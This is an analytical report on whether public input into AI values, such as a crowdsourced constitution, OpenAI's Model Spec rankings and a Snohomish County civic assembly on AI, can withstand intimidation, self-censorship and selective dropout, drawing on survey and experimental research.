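# Can public input into AI values withstand intimidation and selective dropout?

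## How the public is asked what AI should value

AI developers and governments have begun to ask the public how AI systems should behave, and to write rules based on the answers. The rules may govern a chatbot used worldwide or the software that one county uses to handle emergency calls. The practice takes several forms. A *citizens' assembly* (often "civic assembly" in the United States) is a group of people, chosen by lot and balanced to resemble the population, who learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. A *public input process* is a survey or online exercise in which many people rate, vote on or write rules for how an AI system should behave. A *crowdsourced constitution* is a list of principles that a developer compiles from a public input process and uses to train or judge an AI model. The *sponsor* is the company, government or other body that commissions the assembly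 or public input process and decides what to do with the result.

### Why sponsors ask

A small staff at the developer usually chooses how a chatbot answers by default. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) says the company sought outside views because no one person or institution should decide for everyone how an ideal AI behaves, and because defaults matter even when users can adjust a model's personality. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, cite earlier research in which the values that language models expressed matched those of a limited part of society. They also draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argued that principles for AI should be ones that people widely consider fair. People who disagree about the principles may still accept them if the procedure for choosing them gave no party an arbitrary advantage. Huang and colleagues present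 their method as one approach to such a procedure, because all participants are equally able to express views and vote. This equality depends on participants feeling free to answer, and those who fear the consequences have less say than the others even if the software gives everyone the same vote.

Local governments have a more practical motive. In Snohomish County, Washington, the idea of asking residents came from press reports that officials in nearby cities were using ChatGPT to write speeches, answer constituents' emails and draft policy. Councilmember Nate Nehring wanted to know what the public expected, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). Ordinary public meetings are a poor way to find out. A facilitator who used to collect feedback for a nearby city told the station that such meetings tend to attract people already involved in politics,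 often older, retired homeowners, while younger working families stay away.

### A constitution from a crowd

In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a San Francisco organisation that works on public input into technology, asked 1,002 American adults to write principles for a chatbot. A survey company recruited a sample that matched the US population on age, gender, income and geography, but it had no data on race, so the researchers could not balance the sample for it. They also screened out people unfamiliar with "generative AI" (software that produces text or images), because pilots without the screen had given them bad data. Huang and colleagues judged the resulting bias to be small, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. By that figure, about four in ten had not, and the screen excluded many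 people like them.

The participants worked on Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's short statements. The instructions told them that the exercise would produce rules for training an AI chatbot. To get things started the researchers wrote 21 seed statements, seven of them directly inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants could agree, disagree or pass on each statement, and they had to cast at least 30 votes before adding statements of their own, a hurdle that cut down on duplicates and nonsense. Together they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, which comes to about 38 votes each. (The paper prints an average of 34, which does not fit its own totals.)

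Moderation then removed about three quarters of the statements, leaving 275. The researchers took out statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, hateful or offensive, irrelevant, or too badly phrased to understand. The irrelevant ones included requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as that the AI should report illegal activity. Where they could, the researchers rewrote statements instead of deleting them. For example, they turned "Never sexually harass" into a full sentence about what the AI should never do to users. They had set the criteria in advance but acknowledge that applying them took judgement.

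The researchers ranked the 275 statements by a measure that favours agreement across opinion groups, and went down the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas. They chose 95 because Anthropic's constitution contained that many, and they thought training was more likely to succeed if the two documents were similar in length and density. Three people merged overlapping statements by hand. The team then reworded each statement as an instruction for choosing between two answers, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

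Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, uses instructions of this kind to train a model. The model produces pairs of responses to a prompt, a model picks the response in each pair that better fits a principle, and the first model is trained further to favor the kind of response picked. Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's own, with the same data, settings and random seeds. The two constitutions shared roughly half their concepts, and the public's put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. The public model scored lower on bias than the other model in all nine social categories of a standard test and about the same in language and mathematics. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles. Still, changing only the principles produced a measurably different model, so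 anyone who could alter the list of principles would have had a way to alter the model.

### Rankings for OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's 2025 exercise also involved about 1,000 people, but they worked on examples and did not have to read the Model Spec, a public document in which OpenAI describes how its models should behave. The participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

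Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, which were invented user questions on subjects where the best answer depends on values. For each prompt, the participant ranked four candidate responses, gave reasons, and scored criteria for a good answer. According to *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later account released with the data, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to +10. A positive score meant "do this", a negative score meant "avoid this", and the size showed how much they cared. They could also write their own criteria. For a prompt asking whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, some criteria called for arguments on both sides, and another called for a clear, one-sided stance.

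OpenAI did not show these written-in criteria to other participants, so only the person who wrote a criterion rated it. On Polis, by contrast, other people's votes decide what happens to a statement. After language models removed unusable entries, 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria remained. The exercise had 1,000 participants, but an average of only 16.7 people responded to each remaining prompt.

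To compare the rankings with the Spec, OpenAI built a "Model Spec Ranker", an AI model that ranked the same four responses according to its interpretation of the Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used two methods to turn these disagreements into proposed changes. An automated procedure proposed edits and tested whether they improved agreement with participants, and a researcher read the responses and drafted changes by hand. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally but did not take the final wording back to participants, which it lists as a limitation of the study.

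### An assembly in Snohomish County

In May and June 2026, Civic Genius ran an assembly on AI in Snohomish County, which has more than 870,000 residents. Civic Genius is a programme of the National Civic League, a US organisation that promotes public participation, and five foundations funded the assembly. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* describes how the organisers mailed 15,000 letters to randomly chosen addresses. They also delivered about 250 invitations by hand to social service organisations and care providers, to reach people who might have no permanent address. The people who accept such an invitation form the *pool*. A software tool then drew a representative sample of 40 by lot, and the people selected this way are the *panel*.

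The members met for three weekends, about 40 hours, and received $500 each, with childcare available. On the first weekend, they heard from specialists in technology, law and government and reviewed a list of AI tools the county already used. On the second, they acted out scenes, including one about a caller with a medical emergency and an unhelpful automated phone system, and began drafting proposals. On the third, they edited the proposals and voted anonymously on their phones, with the running count shown on a large screen. A recommendation needed at least 80% support to pass. Thirty-five of more than 50 passed, including recommendations that humans always make final decisions and that staff disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails.

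Forty residents were selected for the assembly. *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that 32 came on the first day and 29 took part in the final recommendations. That article was written in partnership with Civic Marketplace, a company whose chief executive spoke at the assembly. KNKX, whose reporter attended, also counts 29 members. So 11 of the 40, more than a quarter, were gone by the time of the vote, and most of them were missing from the start. The loss is easy to overlook because New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, the announcement of a public discussion about the assembly, describes 40 residents deliberating over three weekends.

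### Where each process can fail

The three cases look different, but each follows the same six steps, from invitation to adoption, and we need precise names for the problems that can arise at each step.

*Intimidation* means threats, harassment or feared reprisals that discourage people from taking part or stating a view. It can work even if nobody leaves, because participants may withhold or change their views out of fear, which is called *self-censorship*. *Dropout* means leaving after agreeing or starting to take part, while people who never accept the invitation count as *nonresponse*. Dropout is *selective* when its likelihood depends on who people are or what they think. Intimidation is one of many causes of selective dropout. For example, parents may leave because a babysitter cancelled, and the group then loses their views. *Manipulation* means steering the result by deceiving participants,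 controlling what they see, or adding false or coordinated input.

| Link | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | Organisers contact people by letter or through a survey company | Frightened people do not reply; impostors do |
| Selection | Organisers pick a balanced group from those who replied | The balance covers age or income but misses the trait that fear acts on |
| Participation | People learn and discuss, or work through examples | Harassment and ordinary life drive some out; speakers or organisers slant the material |
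| Answers | People vote, rank and write | Some censor themselves; others vote to a plan |
| Aggregation | A fixed procedure, the *aggregation rule*, turns many answers into one list or score | Small losses tip close results; moderators drop or reword answers |
| Adoption | The sponsor accepts, changes or refuses the result | Outsiders lean on the sponsor; the sponsor keeps only what suits it |

People drop out after they are selected but before they answer, so their votes are missing when the answers are added up. Intimidation can begin before the first meeting, if invited people expect trouble and throw the letter away. Quotas for age or geography won't correct for this, because a bold 40-year-old from the north of the county fills the same quota as a frightened one.

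An assembly probably has more to fear from intimidation and an online process more from false input, although neither is immune to the other danger. Anthropic and CIP collected no names from their online participants, only a random identifier, so a hostile stranger would not know whom to threaten. In Snohomish the vote was secret, but members sat in a classroom together for three weekends, and several gave interviews under their own names about what they thought of AI. KNKX and its partner Cascade PBS agreed not to name members when describing small-group discussions, to protect their privacy and allow candid debate. Faking a participant, however, is much harder at three weekends of meetings than on a web page.

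Huang and colleagues gave participants a form for reporting bad experiences and received no such reports. In Snohomish, a member who said she held "more radical opinions" than most described the dialogue as respectful. The three cases show how these processes work in fairly calm conditions. Evidence on what happens under attack has to come mostly from other sources.

### What robustness means

A process is *robust* to the extent that its result stays the same when a given number of people are frightened off, silenced or replaced. Let R be the result the full group would give without interference, and R(k) the result after interference with k of its members. The less R(k) can differ from R, the more robust the process is against k. For an assembly, the difference is the number of recommendations that cross the threshold in either direction, and for a constitution, it is the number of principles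 that enter or leave the list. The result may hardly change if the k people leave at random, but it can change far more if an attacker chooses them or if they all think alike.

The Snohomish vote shows how small k can be. One proposal, that the county should use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace a whole department or class of job, failed with 79% of the vote. If all 29 members voted, 23 were in favour and six against, one vote short of passing. The proposal would have passed if one opponent had switched sides (24 of 29, or 83%) or not voted (23 of 28, or 82%).

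The result is less sensitive to the loss of supporters than to the loss of opponents. If a proposal has 24 votes for and five against, four supporters can leave and it still passes with exactly 80% (20 of 25), but a fifth departure makes it fail. It also fails if a single supporter stays and votes no out of fear, which leaves 23 votes of 29. Under a high threshold, one supporter frightened into voting no can therefore do as much harm as five who leave, and an attacker who wants a narrowly failing proposal to pass needs to keep only one opponent away. The published result would not show any of this, because it gives percentages of whoever voted.

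### What the sponsors promised

Attackers have more to gain when the sponsor is likely to act on the result, so the risk depends partly on what each sponsor committed to do.

Anthropic and CIP committed to little. They told participants that their answers would become rules for training a chatbot, and they did train one. But in its announcement, CIP called the work a pilot, said it hoped developers would build such processes into their main models, and did not commit to putting the public's model into a product. Anyone who had distorted this constitution would have changed an experiment and any later work guided by it.

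OpenAI went further, because it sought input on the document it uses, the Spec. It adopted some of the proposed changes, deferred others and set others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. It said the adopted changes would appear in the next version. The company made every decision itself, weighing the crowd's preferences against safety policy, product plans and risks that do not show up in rankings of single answers, such as mass political persuasion. OpenAI also said that changes to higher levels of the Spec's hierarchy of instructions were less likely to succeed. This review offers some protection against manipulation, since staff can reject a planted proposal. But they can also reject a sincere proposal that they find inconvenient, and outsiders could have trouble telling the difference.

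The most public commitment came from Snohomish County, where the county council voted 3–1 in July 2025 to use an assembly, according to the local newspaper The Herald's editorial *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026). The newspaper expected the council to hold public hearings and then state which proposals it would or would not implement, and why. *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, a summary by Mehr Demokratie, a German group that campaigns for direct democracy, reports that the council agreed beforehand to receive the proposals and respond to them. Richmond's *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (2026) reports that members presented their report on 8 July 2026 and that the council formally recognised the work.

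Promising to respond to recommendations does not commit a council to adopting them. Councilmember Jared Mead, who co-sponsored the resolution behind the assembly, said in *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* (Sanford, 2026) that the council probably could not adopt everything but that filing the recommendations away would be a disappointment. Some assembly members doubted that the council would take them seriously. Such doubt may increase dropout, since people have less reason to give up a third weekend or put up with abuse for a report they expect nobody to use.

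### Proposals for a global assembly

In 2026 several writers and campaigners sought a public role that went well beyond advising on a company's rulebook or a county's software. The most ambitious proposal came from the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) calls for a citizens' assembly to help set the speed at which companies develop the most powerful systems. They argue that the US and Chinese governments each fear that restraint would give the other an advantage. A slowdown therefore requires assurance that rivals are slowing too, which takes both inspection and a witness all sides find credible. If the laboratories engage the inspectors and set the thresholds, the inspections cannot reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang instead propose an assembly that represents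 humanity's diversity and is independent of both the laboratories and national governments.

Other proposals differ mainly in their timing and in the task they give the public. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* favours in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible, leading up to a global assembly, but concedes that there may not be enough time. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign, whose supporters include the British research body the Ada Lovelace Institute, wants community assemblies and global deliberation at the centre of international AI governance. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency and judge afterwards whether institutions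 had acted legitimately.

All of these would raise the stakes well above those in Snohomish. A verdict that could slow the leading laboratories, or find that a government had overstepped its authority, would give wealthy and powerful opponents a reason to interfere, which a county's email rules never did. After the meetings, some members would also return to countries whose governments had wanted a different verdict.

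## How harassment and the fear of it silence people

Opponents of an assembly or a public input process can intimidate the people taking part by threatening only a few of them and letting the rest hear about it. *Direct targets* receive the abuse themselves, while *onlookers* see or hear about it and realize what might happen to them. People in either group can leave, or stay and censor themselves by saying nothing or giving a milder version of what they think.

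Self-censorship is much harder to detect than dropout, which leaves empty chairs or unfinished questionnaires. A member who keeps quiet still counts as present, and a softened answer looks the same as a sincere one. Researchers have to either compare people who expect others to learn what they say with similar people who do not, or ask people whether they have held back. These two methods do not always identify the same group as self-censoring.

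### From a threat to a changed answer

*Can Social Pressure Stifle Free Speech?* (Morales and Samahita, 2023) presents an economic model of the choice between speaking and staying silent. A person has a private opinion *o*, between 0 and 1, and knows the socially accepted opinion, or norm, *n*. If they speak, they choose a public stance *s* and receive a reward *r*, which differs from person to person. Misrepresenting their own view reduces their payoff by α(s − o)², and disapproval from others reduces it by β(s − n)². The payoff from silence is zero.

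The cheapest stance is a weighted average of the private opinion and the norm:

s = (αo + βn) / (α + β)

The person speaks only if the reward covers the cost that remains at that stance:

r ≥ αβ(o − n)² / (α + β)

Suppose the norm is 0, a person's opinion is 0.8, and α and β are both 1. The best stance is then 0.4 and the cost is 0.32, so someone with a reward of 0.4 speaks, but mildly. If threats then triple β, the best stance falls to 0.2 and the cost rises to 0.48, so the same person goes silent. For a neighbour whose opinion is 0.2, the cost rises only from 0.02 to 0.03, and the neighbour probably keeps talking. The same threats can therefore silence dissenters selectively, even when the people behind them do not choose their targets.

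In this example, the cost never exceeds 0.64, however large β becomes, because the person can always repeat the norm and escape disapproval. Anyone with a reward above 0.64 therefore keeps answering under any amount of pressure, but their answers drift towards the norm. Paying people to finish may thus replace some dropout with self-censorship, making participation figures look better than the quality of the answers warrants.

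All this assumes that people are punished for what they say. If harassers go after anyone who takes part, whatever their opinion, then giving a milder answer won't protect them, and leaving is the only way to avoid harassment.

### Experiments on people who see the risk

In June 2020, for *Do Sexist Comments Hinder Participation in Online Political Discussions?*, Reich and Bachl showed 750 German internet users a screenshot of an online discussion about parental leave, below a news item that quoted a female scientist. Everyone saw neutral comments, and one randomly chosen group also saw a comment and two replies that questioned the scientist's ability because she was a woman. Reich and Bachl had registered in advance their predictions that the sexist comments would discourage women from joining in and would affect men less.

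Seeing the abusive comments made onlookers more afraid of sanctions, but did not significantly reduce women's willingness to post. On a seven-point scale, women's fear of sanctions such as verbal attacks or mobbing rose by 0.38 points, and men's rose by about as much. Willingness to post differed by 0.11 points between women who had seen the comments and women who had not, which was not statistically significant.

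Reich and Bachl give good reasons to be cautious about this result. Participants were already unlikely to comment (2.2 out of 7 on average), so their willingness could not fall much further. For ethical reasons the comments contained no threats or name-calling. Women may also have become used to this level of sexism.

Morales and Samahita (2025), in *Conformity and Silence*, came closer to a real risk. In 2021 and 2023 they recruited 3,152 Americans and asked how much they agreed that trans women should be allowed in women's sports competitions and that many people are too sensitive about race. They then asked permission to post each answer on a public Twitter page, first anonymously and then under the participant's real name. They told participants, truthfully, that they would request the names from the recruitment company, which they expected to refuse. Most participants took the possibility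 seriously, and only 13% of those asked thought publication was extremely unlikely.

Only 24% agreed to be named. About 40% of people who gave strongly liberal answers agreed, although conservative answers were more common in the sample. With party, age, gender and other traits held constant, willingness to be named was 17 percentage points lower among people who gave the most conservative answer than among those who gave the most liberal one. The gap was 22 points among Democrats, 17 among Independents, and 7 among Republicans, where it was not statistically significant. We would expect this pattern if people mainly fear disapproval from their own side.

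Those gaps are correlations. The randomised parts of the study show what happens when the pressure changes:

| What the researchers varied | Effect |
|---|---|
| Participants knew, while giving their opinions, that these might be published | Stated views moved 0.05 towards the liberal end of a 0–1 scale |
| Participants read about people who lost jobs over social media posts | Willingness to be named fell by 2 points, not statistically significant |
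| Participants learned that most of an earlier group had agreed to be named, instead of few | Willingness to be named rose by 5 points |

The first result is direct evidence of softening. It comes almost entirely from the second statement, after participants had faced the question of publication once. The result is also fragile, because it disappeared among participants who had read the text about lost jobs. Morales and Samahita suggest that the text made some people think about free speech and resist.

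That reaction may also explain why the text had so little effect on average willingness to be named. After reading it, older people and those who disliked taking risks became less willing, while younger people and risk-takers became more willing. An average effect close to zero can therefore hide a change in who speaks, which harms a body meant to represent the public.

The third result concerns an old worry that silence spreads, because each person who goes quiet makes speaking look more dangerous to the rest. Participants were told, depending on the version they saw, that 13% or 60% of an earlier group had agreed to be named on the sports question, and 7% or 67% on race. A difference of about 50 points in what people believed about others changed their own willingness by about 5 points. If the response is proportional, ten people falling silent would lead roughly one more to do the same,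 which is a real loss but not a collapse in participation. The ratio could be higher in a small group whose members know one another.

Neither experiment involved an actual discussion. The nearest case that did is a four-week field experiment on Reddit. According to the abstract of *Disentangling Participation in Online Political Discussions with a Collective Field Experiment*, researchers randomly assigned 520 Americans to six private communities and asked them to discuss 20 political issues. Participants who found the discussion toxic, disrespectful or polarised were more likely to stay silent, according to the Max Planck Society's *Online discussions*, but among those who did comment, people with these perceptions commented more. The researchers did not randomise these perceptions, so heavy commenters may simply have encountered more hostility. Still, the split resembles the one between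 cautious and bold participants in the naming experiment.

Toxicity does not reliably drive onlookers away from a platform, either. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2022) reports an experiment in which a browser extension hid toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from randomly chosen users for six weeks. Those users spent less time on the platforms, which suggests that people will read hostile exchanges they would not join.

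### What people report about themselves

Surveys suggest more silence than the experiments do. *Women are less comfortable expressing opinions online than men* (Stevens, Enock and colleagues, 2024) reports a June 2023 survey of 1,992 UK adults for the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI. Only 23% of women were comfortable expressing political opinions online, against 40% of men. Fear of online harms also affected more women, with 59% saying it made them less likely to share opinions, against 41% of men. Yet women were not significantly more likely than men to say that it made them use social media less. Most of the difference between the sexes is therefore in self-censorship, which a count of users would miss.

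In the same survey, people's fears often did not match their own experience. Men reported receiving more physical threats, trolling and hate speech, while women reported more misogyny, cyberstalking and unsolicited sexual images. But women were more afraid of all 15 harms in the survey, including those that men reported more often. Half of the women feared physical threats, compared with a third of the men. When asked where their fears came from, 65% of women and 60% of men named the media, while only about 30% of each named their own experience. A well-publicised attack on one assembly could therefore make people wary of the next, even in a place where nobody has threatened anyone.

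Nadim and Fladmoe (2019), in *Silencing Women?*, found a similar pattern among direct targets in two large Norwegian surveys. More men than women had experienced online harassment, mainly because men received more hostile comments about their opinions. Women and men were equally likely to receive comments about group characteristics, such as gender or ethnicity. But targeted women were more likely than targeted men to become cautious about voicing opinions in public, and the difference was larger when the harassment was more aggressive and more focused on group characteristics.

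*Online Harassment, Digital Abuse, and Cyberstalking in America* (Lenhart, Ybarra and colleagues, 2016) separates self-censorship from leaving more clearly than most surveys. It reports on telephone interviews with 3,002 people aged 15 and over. Of the internet users among them, 27% had at some point decided not to post something for fear of harassment. The share was 41% among women under 30, 33% among men under 30, and 24% among people aged 30 and over. People who had neither seen nor experienced harassment also held back, though less often than those who had. Among victims of harassment, 26% had given up social media, the internet or their phone.

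These answers come from memory, and people may misjudge why they did not post. A yes to "Have you ever held back?" could also mean anything from one withheld post in ten years to a habit of silence. The surveys are therefore better evidence of who feels at risk than of how much speech is lost.

### What people do after an attack

The largest study of behaviour concerns Wikipedia, whose volunteer editors can comment on one another's personal talk pages. For *Toxic comments reduce the activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*, Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier (2023) collected all 57 million such comments in six language editions, used software to identify the toxic ones, and counted the days on which each recipient made an edit. To allow for the ordinary decline in activity, they compared recipients of toxic comments with equally active editors who had received a harmless comment.

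In the 100 days after a toxic comment, Wikipedia editors lost between 0.3 active days (in the Italian edition) and 1.9 (in the French) relative to the comparison group. The 36,332 recipients in the English edition lost an average of 1.2 days. These averages combine many editors who carried on as before with some who never came back. At every stage of their careers, editors were more likely to leave after a toxic comment than after other contributions. The risk of leaving falls steeply with experience. In the English edition, 47% of editors leave after their first contribution, but only 0.7% of those who reach 100 contributions leave at that point. When Smirnov and colleagues simulated 1,000 newcomers, about 200 became long-term contributors in a non-toxic environment and almost none did in a highly toxic one.

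Toxic comments often follow a dispute over an edit, and losing the dispute may itself drive people away. Part of the effect found in the comparison could therefore come from the conflict rather than the insult. The finding about newcomers still matters for assemblies, because nearly all their members are newcomers.

Studies of Twitter have reached different conclusions about whether hostile replies silence people. Wang, Umashankar and colleagues (2025), in *The Chilling*, trained a model to sort replies to journalists into attacks, support and neutral remarks. They found that journalists tended to wait longer before posting again after toxic replies, and that as a conversation went on, both attackers and supporters became scarcer while neutral bystanders became more common. An attacked person may lose visible allies as the exchange turns nastier. But Aleksandric, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2022),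 in *Twitter Users' Behavioral Response to Toxic Replies*, examined 79,800 conversations and found that targets were more likely than other users to keep engaging, often with toxic replies of their own. Targets with verified accounts, who at that time were mostly public figures, were less likely to. In an appendix to their 2023 paper, Morales and Samahita followed people who had tweeted about race or gender and found no significant change in their behaviour in the days after negative replies.

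Some of this disagreement comes from what each team measured. A person who responds angrily to an insult may still avoid the subject for the rest of the year, but counts of replies would record only the first reaction. Twitter users have also chosen to argue in public, unlike people picked by lottery for an assembly.

A natural experiment among economists shows people censoring themselves without dropping out. In early 2025, news outlets reported that US agencies were screening research and grant applications for flagged words, including "diversity", "women" and "climate crisis". *Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) examines 28,081 economics working papers from January 2020 to June 2026. Economists post working papers before journals review them, so changes in what they write appear quickly. The study compares US author teams at universities that depend heavily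 on federal money with teams at universities that depend on it less.

After the change in policy, the share of papers whose summaries used a flagged word in connection with gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points at the more dependent universities relative to the others. That is a substantial drop, since only about 11% of all the papers used such words in this way. The economists at those universities changed what they wrote, with no matching decline in the number of papers. About half of the drop came from papers whose main question was about one of these subjects. The drop also extended to papers that did not acknowledge federal funding, which suggests that authors were reacting to a general sense of risk and not only protecting a particular grant.

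The estimate is not quite statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.052), although a simpler before-and-after comparison is (p = 0.025). When Rohner and colleagues sorted authors by their own university instead of their team's, the effect shrank by half and was no longer significant. The study is reasonable evidence that exposed people self-censor, but weaker evidence of how much they do so.

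### Who is silenced

The surveys suggest that fear silences women more than men, and young women most. The experiments suggest instead that it most silences people whose views are locally unpopular. In the German experiment, sexist comments raised fear equally in women and men. In the naming experiment, women were 5 points less willing than men to be named, but the gap between the two ends of the opinion scale was more than three times as large.

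Which views people hold back depends on who can punish them. Americans with conservative opinions on race and gender held back in 2021 and 2023, when they expected disapproval from other social media users. In 2025 and 2026, economists writing about gender, race and the environment held back under pressure from a government that could withhold money. Rohner and colleagues found that the response varied with economists' exposure to this pressure and their subject, but found no strong evidence that it differed by gender, ethnicity or seniority.

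The two kinds of evidence are compatible if hostility towards an opinion deters people who share it, while hostility towards a group deters its members from speaking on any subject. Nadim and Fladmoe found the widest gap between women and men in the effects of hostility towards a group. Women also seem to be less comfortable to begin with, and a single extra comment in an experiment barely changes that.

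The results for ethnic minorities conflict. Black participants in the naming experiment were 6 points more willing than white participants to be named, and Asian participants were 6 points less willing. But in the 2016 survey, Black Americans were among those more likely to say they censored themselves to avoid harassment. The experiment was about two particular statements, while the survey was about posting in general. Neither study supports treating minorities as a single group that fear affects in the same way.

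Organisers can count the women in a room and notice if they speak less. It is harder to notice when people with unpopular opinions about how an AI system should discuss race go quiet, because nobody has a list of them, and an opinion that is risky in one of the 19 countries where OpenAI's participants lived may be safe in another.

Some silence may also do no harm. In their 2023 paper, Morales and Samahita argue that a deterrent to speaking works as a filter: people who care little about an issue drop out of the debate, and those who care a lot gain influence. Their participants were more willing to publish opinions on issues they considered important. The researchers calculated that the liberal norms of the time raised total welfare but lowered that of Republicans. The argument has some force for open debate, but it suits a public input process badly, because sponsors adopt such processes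 to give everyone an equal say, including people with mild preferences. Participants' willingness to be named also rose markedly with their taste for risk, so the filter would tilt rules for an AI model towards the preferences of people who are more comfortable taking risks.

### From social media to assemblies and paid surveys

None of these studies took place inside a citizens' assembly, and most concern people who speak in public, unpaid, to an audience that can answer back. Several features of assemblies and paid surveys should make the effect smaller. Participants in Anthropic's exercise with CIP left no names, so it would have been hard to single them out for disapproval. Payment gives people another reason to take part, and in the Reddit experiment it did broaden participation, though the Max Planck Society reports that it only moderately reduced the inequality between frequent and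 infrequent commenters. Facilitators can stop abuse between members, whereas few people on Twitter step in when a stranger is abused.

Fear is likely to affect answers to contested questions, such as how a model should treat political or sexual content, more than answers to safe ones, such as whether a chatbot should be polite. The contested questions are also the ones on which OpenAI's participants disagreed most with its existing rules. If the softening in the naming experiment carried over unchanged to OpenAI's scale from −10 to +10, it would move the average rating of a sensitive criterion by about one point. The shift would presumably be smaller among participants who trusted the company to keep their answers private.

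A secret ballot protects members of an assembly when they vote, but not when they make proposals, which they must do aloud in front of people they will meet again the next morning. If the one member who would have suggested an unpopular rule keeps quiet, the rule never reaches the ballot. Members can censor themselves in this way even when nobody outside the assembly is attacking them.

Real intimidation could also be far worse than anything in the experiments. Ethics rules kept researchers from threatening anyone, so their small and null results describe how onlookers respond to mild or distant risks. We can infer little from them about how a member would respond to a threatening letter at home or a call from an employer asking about their weekend at the assembly. The Wikipedia editors are a better guide to how direct targets respond, but even they mostly faced insults from strangers on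 a website they could close. The economists' case suggests that people respond to pressure from an institution that controls their livelihood even when it has not singled them out. An assembly that could slow a large company or embarrass a government would expose some of its members to similar pressure, and those who work for the company or live under the government would have the most reason to keep quiet.

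## Who leaves assemblies and panels, and at what stage

Most of the people an assembly loses never reply to the invitation. Others accept but don't appear on the first day, and a few leave between sessions. Organisers usually know the age and address of the people they lose but not their opinions, so they cannot tell whether one side of a dispute is dropping out. In an experiment in Finland, researchers asked people for their opinions before inviting them, which makes it possible to follow both sides of a dispute from the first letter to the last survey.

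### From 12,000 people to 207

*Deliberation within and across Enclaves* (Grönlund, Herne and Setälä, 2013) examines whether people who agree with one another become more extreme when they discuss politics. In January 2012, the researchers posted a short survey about immigration to a random sample of 12,000 adults in the region around Turku, in south-west Finland. Fourteen questions placed each respondent on a scale from 0 (against immigration) to 14 (in favour). The researchers then invited people with clear views on either side to spend a day discussing the subject in small, moderated groups. They offered a gift certificate worth 90 euros to those who came.

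| Stage | People | Opponents of immigration | Supporters | Opponents' average opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received the first survey | 12,000 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Replied | 4,681 | | | |
| Allowed further contact | 3,232 | | | |
| Received an invitation | 2,601 | 1,304 | 1,297 | 4.28 |
| Volunteered | 805 | 415 | 390 | 4.25 |
| Selected by lot | 366 | 183 | 183 | 4.33 |
| Came | 207 | 86 | 121 | 4.68 |

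The researchers caused two of these reductions, and people's own choices caused the rest. The researchers left out 631 people with views near the middle of the scale, because the experiment needed two distinct camps. They also selected 366 of the 805 volunteers, balancing the group for opinion, age and gender.

The largest loss came at the survey stage, where about 61% of the sample never responded, so their views on immigration are unknown. Among the people invited, opponents and supporters of immigration agreed to come at similar rates (32% and 30%). On the day, 66% of the selected supporters turned up, but only 47% of the selected opponents did. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than once in a thousand times. The researchers had planned eight discussion groups made up only of opponents but had enough people for five.

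The opponents who attended were also milder than those who stayed away. Their average opinion was 4.68, while the published figures imply an average of about 4.0 for the 97 who were absent. This difference is statistically significant and equals a little more than a third of the standard deviation among opponents in the control group. Supporters who attended hardly differed from those who didn't. Because opponents, especially the firmest, were more likely to stay away, average opinion was 7.9 among those who attended, compared with 7.3 among everyone selected.

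Saying yes on a form is easier than turning up and facing a room of strangers. Members of the control group only had to keep filling in surveys at home. If that group came entirely from the 439 volunteers whom the lottery left out, as the design implies, then 84% of the opponents and 85% of the supporters completed their surveys, so opponents were about as reliable as supporters when they could take part from home. Morales and Samahita's model of social pressure would predict this if opponents expected other people at a university research event to disapprove of them.

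Across the whole recruitment, however, age and life situation predicted dropout better than opinion did. People in early middle age were the most likely to drop out, probably because they had the least free time. Hostility to immigration and reluctance to face conflicting opinions also predicted dropout. Education may explain part of the opinion gap too. It was related to views on immigration, and 21% of those who came had a master's degree, against 13% of the control group, so some opponents may have stayed away for reasons connected with their schooling rather than their views.

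The researchers excluded moderates, which set the two camps further apart than they would be in an ordinary assembly and probably enlarged the effect. But Grönlund and colleagues mention no threats against anyone. The gap of 19 percentage points between the two sides opened at a calm, one-day research event, and intimidation aimed at one side would add to it.

### People who never accept an invitation

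Only 7% of the original Finnish sample volunteered. *Nonparticipation in democratic assemblies*, by Kübler and Rochat, reports that the initial response to invitations is also low for assemblies drawn by lot, usually well below 10%. Better-educated and politically active people usually remain overrepresented even after organisers try to correct the balance.

Kübler and Rochat studied three communities in the Swiss canton of Glarus to learn what keeps people away from local assemblies. These assemblies pass local laws and approve the budget. Any citizen aged 16 or over may attend, with no lottery, and people vote by raising their hands in front of their neighbours. Usually 4% to 5% of citizens attend. In a survey of 2,710 voters in autumn 2020, 47% said they had not attended in the previous five years, and 13% said they had always or almost always attended.

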